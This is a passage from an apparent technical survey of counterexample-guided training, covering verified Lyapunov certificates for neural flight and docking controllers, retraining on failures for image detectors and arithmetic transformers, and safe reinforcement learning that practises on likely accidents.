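An exact solver also tends to return few points, and a network can correct its behavior at one point without improving nearby. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, tried to prevent this in a controller for docking spacecraft. A 12-kilogram craft must reach another craft while obeying a speed limit that gets stricter as it approaches. Their function V has to be low at every starting state, high at every unsafe state, and falling at each step until the craft docks. Since V starts low and keeps falling, the craft cannot reach an unsafe state.

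Mandal and colleagues train the controller and V until the loss is zero on all the sampled states, then call Marabou, an exact verifier for neural networks. If Marabou returns a counterexample, they sample several states close to it and add these to the training data. They don't need to label these states, because the condition applies to them too and the loss measures any violation. They hope the network will learn smooth behavior across the neighborhood. For the same reason, they cut the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 when retraining, treating each round as fine-tuning.

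They ran each task five times with a 12-hour limit. With an ordinary certificate, only one run succeeded, on the smallest set of starting positions, a square extending 1 meter from the target in each direction. Setting V by hand in the goal and unsafe regions extended this to 3 meters. A chain of five certificates, each guiding the craft to where the next could take over, reached 11 meters in about 5.7 hours. All of these runs used the same sampling method, so they don't show how much the neighboring points helped.

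### Many cheap counterexamples and one proof

Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with a gradient search. It starts from random states in the box and repeatedly adjusts each one in the direction that makes the violation worse, moving it back whenever it leaves the box. A graphics processor can do this for a large batch of states at once. The search maximizes

min(ReLU(V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + c₀H(x′), ρ − V(x)),

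where H measures how far the next state lies outside the box and c₀ is a weight. The second term is positive only inside S, so states outside it never count as violations. Training lowers this quantity on all the counterexamples collected so far, with extra terms that enlarge S and keep the networks' weights small. The expensive verification happens only after training.

The restriction to S was essential. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box but certified only the states below the lowest value of V on the box's edge. For the point in the plane, with a box from −1 to 1 in each direction, those states form a disc covering 79% of the square, while the new condition certifies the whole square. For a drone, the old condition made training impossible because the gradient search could always find another counterexample, probably because the box included states from which no certificate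 of this kind could guarantee recovery. The condition itself was at least partly at fault, as with property 2 of ACAS Xu.

The drone is a two-dimensional quadrotor, a simplified model that moves only in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are two coordinates, the tilt, and the rates of change of all three. The controller is a tiny network with two hidden layers of eight units. In the first version, called state feedback, the controller receives the true state. In a harder version, called output feedback, it does not receive the true state and must rely on distance readings from a lidar sensor. A second network estimates the state, and the proof must cover eight variables, four for the drone and four for the estimation errors. Verification took 1.1 hours for state feedback and 8.9 hours for output feedback.

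So the counterexamples that gradient search found with little compute were good enough for training, even though such a search can't prove that no violations exist. However, the long verification times suggest that the trained models were harder to verify than they needed to be.

### Correct everywhere but hard to prove

Yang and colleagues used the verifier α,β-CROWN, which calculates a certified bound on the violation across a whole box of states. A bound of zero or less proves the condition for that box. A positive bound may reflect a real violation or just a loose calculation, so the verifier splits the box and tries again. The verifier encloses each nonlinear operation between linear functions, which fit more tightly as the boxes shrink (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*).

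A model can have no counterexamples and still be hard to verify, as a one-dimensional example shows. Let V(x) = |x|, suppose each step multiplies the state by 0.9, and require only that V fall, which it does from every state except 0. A crude verifier might bound the old and new values of V separately. For states between 0.5 and 1, the new value could be as high as 0.9 and the old one as low as 0.5, so these bounds show only that V rises by no more than 0.4. The verifier has to cut the range into ten equal pieces before every piece passes, and for the hardest piece, from 0.5 to 0.55, the bound is only 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.5 = −0.005. If each step multiplied the state by 0.4 instead, the whole range would pass without being cut, with a bound of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

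Training on counterexamples does not distinguish between these two systems, because neither has any. It stops once the violations are gone, even if the condition holds by a margin too small for a quick proof. The computation needed for a proof grows rapidly with the number of dimensions, since dividing each of six dimensions into ten pieces makes a million boxes. α,β-CROWN would settle this linear example immediately, but its bounds also loosen when the controller, the dynamics and V are nonlinear.

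### Training on the bounds

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, addressed this by training on the certified bounds themselves. Their method, CT-BaB, covers the box B with smaller boxes and treats each of them as a training example. If g(x) is the violation at a state x, and ḡ(b) is the certified bound on g over a small box b, the loss is

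L = average over all b of [ReLU(ḡ(b) + ε) + λ · ReLU(g(x_b) + ε)] + L_extra.

The first term is positive until the bound proves the condition for the box with a margin of ε, which Shi and colleagues set to 0.0001. Because the bound is built from differentiable operations, training can adjust the weights to lower the bound. In the one-dimensional example, this term would keep pushing the 0.9 system toward stronger correction after it had no counterexamples left.

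The second term is the familiar counterexample penalty. Here x_b is the worst state that a short gradient search finds in the box, and λ, also 0.0001, gives the penalty a small weight. Shi and colleagues keep it for two reasons. It helps training remove most real violations quickly, and the bounds are then used to remove the rest. It also works on boxes where the bound is still too loose to prove anything, by helping ensure that at least no known counterexample remains. A positive bound alone could mean that the controller is wrong or that the box is too large, whereas a counterexample shows that splitting the box won't be enough.

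L_extra is a penalty that CT-BaB adds when too few randomly sampled states lie in S. It prevents training from satisfying the condition vacuously. If V exceeded ρ almost everywhere, S would be nearly empty and the condition would hold for almost no useful states.

CT-BaB changes the boxes during training. For the quadrotor, it starts with a grid of 46,336 boxes. After each pass through the data, it halves every box whose bound is still positive. It tries cutting the box along each dimension and keeps the cut whose two halves have the lowest total loss. If halving a box by tilt gives losses of 0.3 and 0.1, and halving it by height gives 0.25 and 0.25, it cuts by tilt. Most of the splitting therefore happens where the condition is hard to prove. A box that has passed can later fail as the weights change, and CT-BaB then splits it too.

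Training ended with 29 million boxes for the state-feedback quadrotor, of which 95.6% passed without further splitting. α,β-CROWN then split the rest until it had proved the condition for all of them. It started from the boxes left by training, so it did not have to repeat the earlier splits.

### The quadrotor results

Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with the method of Yang and colleagues on both versions of the quadrotor. Region size is the volume of the certified region in the units of the state variables, so sizes can be compared only within the same version.

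| Quadrotor version | Method | Training | Verification | Total | Region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State feedback | Yang and colleagues | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.24 h | 3.29 |
| State feedback | CT-BaB | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.51 h | 54.39 |
| Output feedback | Yang and colleagues | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.02 h | 0.0000000067 |
| Output feedback | CT-BaB | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 0.0000011 |

With state feedback, verification was 80 times faster and the certified region 16 times larger. With output feedback, verification was 11 times faster and the region 164 times larger. But much of the computation had moved into training. In total, CT-BaB took longer for the state-feedback quadrotor and less time for the output-feedback version.

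The verification times also depend on reusing the boxes saved from training. Without them, the state-feedback proof took 144 seconds, still far less than 1.1 hours, so the model itself was easier to verify. The output-feedback proof did not finish within 12 hours without the boxes. It covered a much larger region than the 8.9-hour proof, so the two times are not directly comparable, but its speedup relied on the saved boxes.

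In many dimensions, a large difference in volume can correspond to a modest difference in width. A region 164 times larger in eight dimensions is only about 1.9 times as wide in each, and one 16 times larger in six dimensions is about 1.6 times as wide. The certified regions also fill only about 1% of the box that Shi and colleagues searched with state feedback, and about 0.1% with output feedback. Drones that start elsewhere in the box may still recover, as Yang and colleagues often saw in simulation, but their recovery isn't guaranteed.

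The proof again makes held-out counterexamples unnecessary inside the certified region. It is less clear how much the training worsens ordinary performance. Shi and colleagues mainly compared verification time and region size, which are poor indicators of how much energy a controller uses or how smoothly it flies.

Later reruns support the quadrotor result but show that training is unreliable. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran each method five times with different random seeds. Two of these researchers had also worked on CT-BaB. For the state-feedback quadrotor, the average region size was 2.3 with the method of Yang and colleagues and 44.5 with CT-BaB, close to the original ratio. CT-BaB succeeded in four of the five runs, and the older method in all five. CT-BaB succeeded in only one run at balancing a pole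 on a cart. On one version of a path-following task, the older method produced the larger region and succeeded more often.

### What counterexamples can and cannot do

The 2025 study also tested how much counterexamples contribute. Its training has two stages. The first uses simulated flights and an equation that describes the true region of attraction to produce a controller that mostly works. The second removes counterexamples found by gradient search. Li and colleagues tried each stage alone on the pole-balancing task:

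| Training | Passed simulated runs | Passed gradient search | Passed formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Counterexamples only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When training started from scratch, counterexamples accumulated faster than training could remove them. Counterexamples were more useful when training started from a working controller, because they led to a system with a proof rather than one that had only passed simulations. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) also found that the starting point matters. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, they report that training a controller and V together from random weights often fails. They first train the controller to imitate a classical one designed for a linear approximation of the system. They then train on counterexamples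 from gradient search, which takes less compute, and add any that an exact mixed-integer solver finds between rounds.

The second stage was less successful on a twelve-variable model of a quadrotor moving in three dimensions. Even after extended training, Li and colleagues often found new counterexamples when they searched for longer. Yet more than a million simulated flights from the learned region all converged to the target. These results are consistent because V can rise for one step without the drone crashing. The simulations only sample the region, so they do not prove that every flight from it will converge.

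Gradient search is weakest near the end of training, when few violations remain. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact verifier that divides the state space into the pieces on which a ReLU network V is linear and checks each piece. It returns a counterexample from every piece that violates the condition, and the training procedure then moves each counterexample to the worst violation nearby. For a two-jointed robot arm, an early version of V had 545 violating pieces and a late version had one. α,β-CROWN, which began with a gradient search, found a counterexample to the early version in under 3 seconds but needed 53 minutes for the late version. Hyperlyve found a counterexample to the late version in 13 seconds.

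This could supply training with many counterexamples as well as exact ones. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that the wider coverage improves training, but their benchmarks compare whole tools and do not isolate this effect. Hyperlyve trains only V and leaves the controller fixed, so a counterexample cannot improve how the system flies.

### Few dimensions and known dynamics

Yarbrough and colleagues certified systems with up to ten state variables, but the ten-variable system is a model of an epidemic with no controller. Their largest system with a neural controller, the robot arm, has four. Among these studies, the largest fully verified system with a controller is still the output-feedback quadrotor, which has eight. Li and colleagues could not verify the full condition for their six-variable systems, which run in continuous time and require harder calculations. Yarbrough and colleagues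 also proved that checking a ReLU network V is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Training, like the repair loop for ACAS Xu, may also never produce a model that passes.

Most proofs leave out a small area around the target, where V and its required decrease both approach zero and rounding errors matter. Hyperlyve excludes states within one millionth of the target in every coordinate, whereas Yarbrough and colleagues give a figure of 0.01 or 0.1 for some rival tools. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note that such a proof can show that the system gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it exactly.

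The proofs also assume that the equations of motion are known and correct. A certificate for the quadrotor covers a planar drone of a given mass, with no wind or worn motors. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) loosens this assumption by searching for counterexamples over both the states and a range of system parameters. Its first stage of training stops once fewer than 1% of samples violate the condition and the collection of counterexamples has stopped growing, which is far from a proof. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) starts from measured data and uses the SMT solver dReal to obtain a formal proof for a system with three state variables, an iron ball held up by a magnet.

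## Retraining on checked failures in road images and arithmetic

The flight-controller methods could reduce a violation directly because they could calculate how it depended on the network's weights. But many checkers return only whether an output is right or wrong. If the developer can also obtain the right answer, they can pair it with the failed input as an ordinary labeled example and train without a special loss or solver. Researchers have tried this with a car detector and with small transformers that do arithmetic. In both cases, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from using failures rather than just adding new data.

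### Road images with known answers

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues retrained SqueezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around the cars in road images. Their image generator places one to three cars, drawn from 36 models, on one of 35 road backgrounds and records the correct boxes. Fourteen numbers, including the cars' positions, the brightness and the contrast, describe each image.

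Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real car, and recall is the share of real cars that the detector finds. An image is a counterexample if either figure is below 75%. Each image has at most three cars, so missing one always makes the image a counterexample. One false box beside three correct ones does not, because precision is then exactly 75%.

The detector had about 98% precision and recall on 750 generated images after training on 1,500 others. Random sampling still found 103 counterexamples in 10,000 tries.

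### The error table

Dreossi and colleagues record each counterexample as a row in an error table, whose columns are features such as the background, the car model and the brightness. They use the table to explain the failures and to find more of them.

For features without a natural order, such as car models, they count which combinations occur most often. Of 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car driving away and the other cars facing the camera. They conclude that the detector misses white cars driving away on forest roads. But 13 is 2.6% of the failures, and the count is weak evidence unless we also know how often the detector handles the same combination correctly.

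For ordered features, such as brightness, the paper uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. The sideways position of the first car had the largest weight, 0.74, so the failures are spread widely over that feature. This suggests that the detector can fail wherever the car is. The paper gives this interpretation, but it also gives the opposite one, that the detector is sensitive to the car's position.

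The evidence is stronger that the table helps find counterexamples. When Dreossi and colleagues restricted the search to the features the analysis had picked out, they found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 tries, about three times as many as with random sampling. Their later VERIFAI toolkit offers three ways to choose training images: picking rows of the table at random, picking the rows most similar to each other, or generating new images from the principal components.

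### Gains over standard augmentation

The usual way to stretch a small set of images is to alter them. Dreossi and colleagues cropped, flipped and blurred half of the training images as a baseline. They compared this with adding new counterexamples, which they found in several ways:

- Random sampling gives every setting of the generator an equal chance.
- A Halton sequence spreads the samples more evenly, leaving fewer gaps.
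- Cross-entropy sampling shifts toward settings that have already produced failures.
- A distance rule samples at random but requires the counterexamples to differ from each other by at least 0.5. A different background or car model adds 1 to the distance, while moving one car slightly might add 0.48, too little for the rule to keep both images.

They tested every version on a mixture of held-out counterexamples from all four searches:

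| Change to the training set | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Standard augmentation of 750 images | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 counterexamples, random | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 counterexamples, Halton | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 750 counterexamples, cross-entropy | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| 750 counterexamples, distance rule | 76.7% | 88.2% |
| 250 images found with the error table | 76.6% | 88.1% |

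All the counterexample sets raised precision more than standard augmentation did, and all but the cross-entropy set also raised recall more. The distance rule, meant to keep near-copies out of the training set, did no better than random sampling. The error table gave almost the same result with a third of the images.

The held-out counterexamples came from the same generator as the training images and used the same backgrounds and cars, so this is a fairly easy test of generalization. Dreossi and colleagues did not test on real photographs.

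### Repeating the search

In another experiment, Dreossi and colleagues ran several rounds of the counterexample-guided loop. The first round raised precision on held-out counterexamples from 70% to 82% and recall from 80% to 92%. The next search still found plenty of failures. The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and the researchers stopped the fourth after more than 50. They regard the growing difficulty of finding failures as an informal sign of reliability, which is reasonable if each search explores the same range of images.

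Across 12 retrained versions, precision on the original test images never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points, and recall always rose slightly. However, some of the improvement on counterexamples was lost in the third round. The best second-round detector had a precision of 86% on the held-out counterexamples from the first search. The four third-round versions had between 71% and 84% on the same images, even though their training sets still included the earlier counterexamples.

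### Failures or just new images?

The comparison lacks an important baseline of 750 new images chosen at random, regardless of whether the detector gets them right. The counterexamples were new scenes, while standard augmentation only altered scenes the detector had already seen, so some of the counterexamples' advantage may come from being new.

A later study, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), tested an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along a runway. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 meters of the centerline in 10 seconds and stay there. The retrained network managed this in 82% of simulated runs. The researchers then trained it further with 20% more images. Ordinary random images, the baseline, raised the success rate to 85%. Images drawn from conditions in which the network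 tended to fail left it at 82%, and images of a runway intersection, a known weak point, lowered it to 73%.

Emphasizing the weak points worked better when Fremont and colleagues built a whole new training set with extra images of the intersection and the start of the runway. The success rate was 86%, but the network steered worse along the rest of the runway than versions trained on ordinary images.

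Hard cases helped more clearly in *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a language for describing scenes. Replacing 30% of a training set of random two-car images with images of overlapping cars raised recall on overlapping cars from 82.1% to 90.1%, with no loss on ordinary two-car images. The training set stayed the same size, so the gain came from the choice of images. But these images represented a whole category of difficult scenes rather than individual failures that a checker had found.

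The variety of the added images seems to matter. An extended version of *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) started with one image in which a detector mistook a single car for three. Replacing a tenth of the training set with cropped, flipped and blurred copies of that image lowered precision on ordinary images from 82.9% to 78.7%. The researchers then varied the scene and found that the car's closeness to the camera contributed to the error. Using varied images of close cars instead raised precision to 87.4%. When those images were also limited to cars seen at a shallow angle, precision rose only to 84.0%.

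More recent results on choosing synthetic images are mixed. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, got better results from far fewer images by generating ones that were hard for the model. Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, added generated images to six small datasets. Choosing at random which objects to regenerate raised the average detection score by 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, while favoring the detector's weakest classes raised it by 0.010. A filter that removed flawed images and favored varied ones lowered the score in 11 of 18 comparisons. With three training runs per condition, these differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that targeting weaknesses is better.

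### A curriculum of wrong sums

Vejendla (2025), in *Teaching by Failure*, applied the same idea to small transformers that learn addition, sorting and bracket matching. The addition model starts with 10,000 sums of numbers with up to three digits. Training then goes through five rounds, each with four steps:

1. A script generates 50,000 new sums.
2. The model answers them, and Python checks the answers.
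3. The script collects the sums that the model got wrong, together with the correct answers.
4. The model trains further on these and all the earlier data, so that it does not forget what it had learned.

Between the third and fourth steps, a diversity filter breaks each example into short runs of characters. It compares a new example with each existing one by dividing the number of runs they share by the number that occur in either. If any of these ratios is above a threshold such as 0.9, the filter discards the new example.

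"123+456" and "123+457" share five of their seven distinct two-character runs, a ratio of 0.71, so the filter would keep both. Two sums of 11-digit numbers that differ only in the last digit would score about 0.91, so the filter would discard one. The filter removes near-copies of the text, but two sums that expose the same carrying mistake can have entirely different digits, so the training set can still contain many examples of the same error. Vejendla did not test the loop without the filter.

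To measure performance on longer inputs, Vejendla plotted accuracy against length for lengths missing from the initial training data, and took the area under the curve. The results for addition were:

| Training | Accuracy up to three digits | Area for longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Initial data only | 98.2% | 0.02 |
| Plus uniformly generated sums | 97.5% | 0.09 |
| Standard curriculum, from short to long | 98.1% | 0.15 |
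| ALiBi, initial data only | 98.8% | 0.45 |
| Counterexample curriculum | 99.4% | 0.61 |

ALiBi is a change to the model's architecture that removes the usual position codes and reduces each character's attention to characters further away.

The counterexample curriculum had the largest area and did not reduce accuracy on short sums. Vejendla describes the improvement as up to 30 times greater length extrapolation. This matches the ratio of two areas, 0.61 divided by 0.02, so it does not mean the model can add numbers 30 times as long.

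The kinds of error also changed. In the first round, 65% of the failures involved a single carry, and by the fourth only 5% did. Errors involving several carries peaked at 55% in the second round, and answers of the wrong length peaked at 45% in the third. Training may have fixed simple errors first, but the sums were also getting longer, which creates more chances for several carries, so single-carry errors could make up a smaller share of the failures without becoming much rarer. Counting each kind of error on the same set of sums after every round would show whether training fixed the simple ones first.

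### Whether the model extrapolated

Extrapolation means handling lengths that are absent from training. The initial data stop at three digits, but the generator draws lengths from 3 to 3 + 2t digits in round t. Vejendla's algorithm numbers the five rounds from 0 to 4, so the last can include 11-digit numbers. Early on, the model gets nearly all the longer sums wrong, so they are added to the training data with correct answers. If both numbers in a sum have the same length, about two-thirds of the 50,000 sums in round 1 have four or five digits. That round could add more than 30,000 longer sums to a training set that began with 10,000 short ones. The model's success on sums of four to 11 digits is therefore mostly success on lengths it has trained on.

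Vejendla's model is unlikely to truly extrapolate because it uses sinusoidal position codes, which mark each character's absolute place in the text. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (Jelassi, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained models on sums of up to five digits. With absolute positions, the best model got 3.1% of six-digit sums right and none of the longer sums tested, because it had to learn the rules of addition separately for each position. With relative positions, which record the distance between characters, the best models got 99.9% of 10-digit sums right.

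A few long examples may be enough. Jelassi and colleagues also trained models to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit ones. When 50 of the 5,000 training examples contained 35-digit numbers, the models learned to multiply numbers of that length too. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues point out in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) that this is not strictly generalization beyond the training data.

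Lee and colleagues trained a model to add longer numbers by using its own answers as training data. The model first learned to add numbers of up to 10 digits from correct examples. In each later round, it added numbers one digit longer than any it had trained on, a filter discarded suspiciously short answers, and the model trained on the rest. After 60 rounds, it was over 98% accurate on numbers of up to 70 digits. Vejendla's loop instead gets the correct answers from Python.

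The comparison with ALiBi is therefore uneven. The ALiBi model trained only on short sums, so its 0.45 comes from extrapolation, while much of the 0.61 probably comes from training on longer sums. Vejendla did not combine ALiBi with the curriculum.

Failures may still be a better source of longer training examples than arbitrary sums. The standard curriculum also included longer inputs and scored only 0.15, although that depends on how long they were. On sorting, the counterexample curriculum reached an area of 0.25 in 5.6 hours, compared with 16.5 hours for uniformly generated data. But the uniform method scored only 0.16 in the main sorting results, so it had probably not finished improving when Vejendla compared the methods.

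Training on addition transferred little to subtraction. The model got 5.2% of subtraction problems right, compared with 0.1% for the model trained only on the initial data.

A perfect checker also cannot find failures that the generator rarely produces. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained sorting models that scored 100% on random lists. Some of these models could not sort shuffled runs of consecutive integers, which are rare in random lists of the training length but common in longer ones. A loop that generated random short lists would probably have found nothing to correct.

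### A confidence rule in place of a checker

Vejendla also tested the curriculum on three text-classification tasks, where no program can determine the right answer. The "verifier" for these tasks is a rule that flags a training text if it is among the longest quarter and the model gives its human-assigned label a probability below 0.5. The rule uses existing labels and does not check a specification. On yes-or-no questions, a probability below 0.5 for the correct label means that the model chose the wrong answer. With more than two classes, the rule can also flag texts that the model classified correctly, because the correct label can be the model's first choice with a probability of only 0.4.

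Vejendla checked 200 flagged news articles by hand and found that the model had misclassified 178 of them (89%). This check does not show how many errors the rule missed. The curriculum raised the area for longer texts on all three tasks, for example from 0.14 to 0.42 on news articles. ALiBi did better on all three, with 0.51 on news articles, and needed no search for failures.

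## Reinforcement learners that train on their likely accidents

When Vejendla's model got a sum wrong, a script supplied the right answer, so training could pair the error with its correction. An agent that crashes a car produces only a run, the sequence of states and actions that ended in the crash. The run doesn't show which action caused the crash or what the agent should have done instead. Kresse and colleagues point out that a car approaching an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop. Every action in the last few steps then leads to a collision, and the mistake was failing to brake earlier, when the car still seemed safe.

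The credit assignment problem is working out which earlier actions deserve the blame or credit for a later result. An early paper, *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta), refined a single trained agent against a safety specification. *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) did the same for teams of agents, using gradient updates that targeted counterexamples found in testing. Three other methods from 2023 and 2024 handle credit assignment in different ways. These three are now mainly of historical interest, because work from 2026 has tested the value of counterexamples more carefully.

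### When several runs form one counterexample

Researchers usually describe an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

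Since chance affects the outcome, no policy may be able to rule out accidents entirely. A safety rule can instead limit their probability:

P≤λ [F unsafe].

Here F means "eventually", so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state must be at most λ.

Suppose a robot has to pass a stairwell with λ = 0.2. The short route takes three steps along the edge, and on each step the robot has a 10% chance of falling. It can fall in three ways:

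- on the first step, with probability 0.1;
- on the second step, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09;
- on the third step, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081.

No single run has a probability above the limit, and the two most likely runs add up to only 0.19. All three add up to 0.271, which is above the limit, so together they form a counterexample. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) also uses "counterexample" to mean a set of violating runs whose total probability exceeds the limit.

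One fall therefore doesn't show that the robot's policy breaks the rule. The robot takes the same actions in the 72.9% of runs in which it gets past the stairwell. It should change its decision to take the short route.

Any policy that respects the limit must differ from the faulty one on at least one run in the counterexample. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) uses this fact to train agents that cannot observe the full state. Its method searches these runs for a point where a second policy, the adviser, would have acted differently. There may be no such point if the adviser also breaks the limit.

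Zhou and Li used counterexamples to add information that human demonstrations lacked. Their agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid and moves at random 20% of the time. The expert's policy had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations were safe. An agent that inferred the rewards from these demonstrations learned where the goal was but not where the danger was, and its risk was 82.6%. Zhou and Li then added counterexamples from a model checker as examples of what to avoid. The risk fell to 19.0% under a limit of 20%, and to 4.2% under a limit of 5%. However, the model checker needed the exact transition probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment doesn't have.

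### Practicing in a model of past accidents

Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, start with an agent that knows nothing about its environment and discovers hazards by running into them. It uses Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s as an estimate of the total reward to come. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, it replaces Q(s, a) with

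(1 − α)Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′, a′)),

where α is the learning rate, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state.

This update is slow to carry the penalty for a crash back to earlier actions. Suppose that driving on from state A takes a car to state B, where both braking and driving on end in a crash with a reward of −1. All values start at 0, α is 1 and γ is 0.9. The first crash lowers the value of only one action in B. The other action still has a value of 0, so driving on from A does too. After a second crash, both actions in B have a value of −1. The value of driving on from A drops to −0.9 only on the third trip. Braking at A is then the better choice, but the car is already in B and about to crash again.

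Ji and Filieri move much of this repetition into a simulation:

1. The agent explores the real environment while a statistical test tracks how often it has accidents.
2. If the accident rate is probably above λ, exploration stops. The method groups the visited states into boxes, labels each box safe or unsafe, and estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded runs. On one grid, this reduced 3,200 states to 30.
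3. An optimizer extracts a small part of the model in which the risk exceeds λ. It favors actions that the agent currently values highly and is therefore likely to take. It then excludes some of these choices and repeats the search to find different counterexamples.
4. The agent practices in each of these sub-models on matching transitions from its past runs, with a penalty for reaching an unsafe state. It then resumes exploring.

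Each sub-model allows only one action per box, so the agent may need several sub-models to learn that both actions in B fail. The optimizer took 0.08 to 3.9 seconds on average, and each practice phase used 6 to 21 counterexamples.

The four test environments were a grid with two goals to visit in order, a slippery frozen lake, a continuous version of the first grid, and a map of Martian terrain. The baselines were ordinary Q-learning in the first two and DQN, which stores the values in a neural network, in the others. The results are averages over ten runs:

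| Environment | Safe runs, baseline | Safe runs, with counterexamples | Reward, baseline | Reward, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 29.9% | 57.2% | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Frozen lake | 33.9% | 44.3% | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Continuous grid | 54.8% | 68.7% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Mars | 68.1% | 77.5% | 0.95 | 0.86 |

A rival method that adjusts the reward according to a temporal rule had 38.7% safe runs on the grid and 40.1% on the lake.

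Ji and Filieri say that their method reduced violations by an average of 40.3%. That figure matches the average relative increase in safe runs, but violations fell by about 29%. The share of safe runs was also below the required level (65% on the lake and 80% elsewhere) in every environment. These figures include accidents from early in training, so the finished agents may be safer.

The evaluation did not include a separate test from new starting states. It also had no baseline that spent the same extra practice on ordinary past runs, so some of the gain may come from practicing more.

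The model can mislead the agent in two ways. It treats unexplored areas as safe, so the agent has to have an accident in a new area before it can practice avoiding it. The boxes also have a minimum size, so the model may label a narrow safe passage between two hazards as unsafe. If the best route uses that passage, practice discourages the agent from taking it. Ji and Filieri prove that learning still converges to a policy with the highest reward if at least one such policy satisfies the rule. If none does, the agent can end up with an unsafe policy.

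### Reducing the reward for imagined accidents

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, replaced the boxes with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will see and what its actions will lead to. Training starts from recorded states and uses the world model to generate imagined runs of 15 steps. The method, counterexample-guided policy optimization (COPT), gives each state in a run a cost:

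cost(s_t) = Σₖ₌₁ⁿ γᵏ⁻¹ · C · [s_{t+k} breaks the rule].

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and C is the cost of one violation. A run is a counterexample if its cost is at least γⁿ⁻¹C, the cost of a single violation at the last step.

Policy-gradient training normally makes an action more likely in proportion to G_t, the reward that follows it. COPT replaces G_t with

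(1 − W_t) · G_t − α · G_t^C, where W_t = 1 / (1 + exp(−(cost(s_t) − γⁿ⁻¹C)/κ)).

G_t^C is the total cost that follows the action, α sets the weight of the penalty, and κ sets how sharply W_t rises from 0 to 1. The first term reduces the reward for actions that lead to a violation. An action with no reward has no effect on training, so the second term is needed to make these actions less likely.

COPT aims to reduce the reward from counterexamples to zero, but the published settings (C = 10, κ = 10 and γ = 0.997) have a milder effect. By the formula, a safe run keeps about 72% of its reward, a run with one violation keeps about half, and a run with five keeps about 2%. Because γ is so close to 1, an action 15 steps before a violation gets nearly as much blame as the last action before it. COPT can therefore distinguish actions before an accident from those after it, but can't identify which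 action caused the accident.

A shield also protects the agent while it acts. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures. If fewer than 99% of them look safe, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the system in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot or car uses camera images to reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas. Their baseline used the same kind of world model and an automatically adjusted penalty, but no shield. They also tried the shield with a simple fixed penalty, which is the COPT formula without W_t. The table gives the final reward and the total number of violations during training, averaged over five runs:

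| Task | Baseline | Shield and simple penalty | Shield and COPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 19.2; 24,996 | 17.3; 9,354 | 18.2; 10,766 |
| PointGoal2 | 15.8; 52,157 | 10.6; 29,720 | 9.2; 30,839 |
| CarGoal1 | 11.2; 28,639 | 8.9; 11,423 | 6.0; 14,500 |

COPT had 41% to 57% fewer violations than the baseline, but its reward was 42% lower on PointGoal2 and 47% lower on CarGoal1. The simple penalty had slightly fewer violations than COPT on every task, so the counterexample weighting probably contributed little to safety. The weighting may make long training more stable. After ten times as much training on PointGoal1, the reward was 18.7 with COPT and 16.6 with the simple penalty, although the margins of error overlap.

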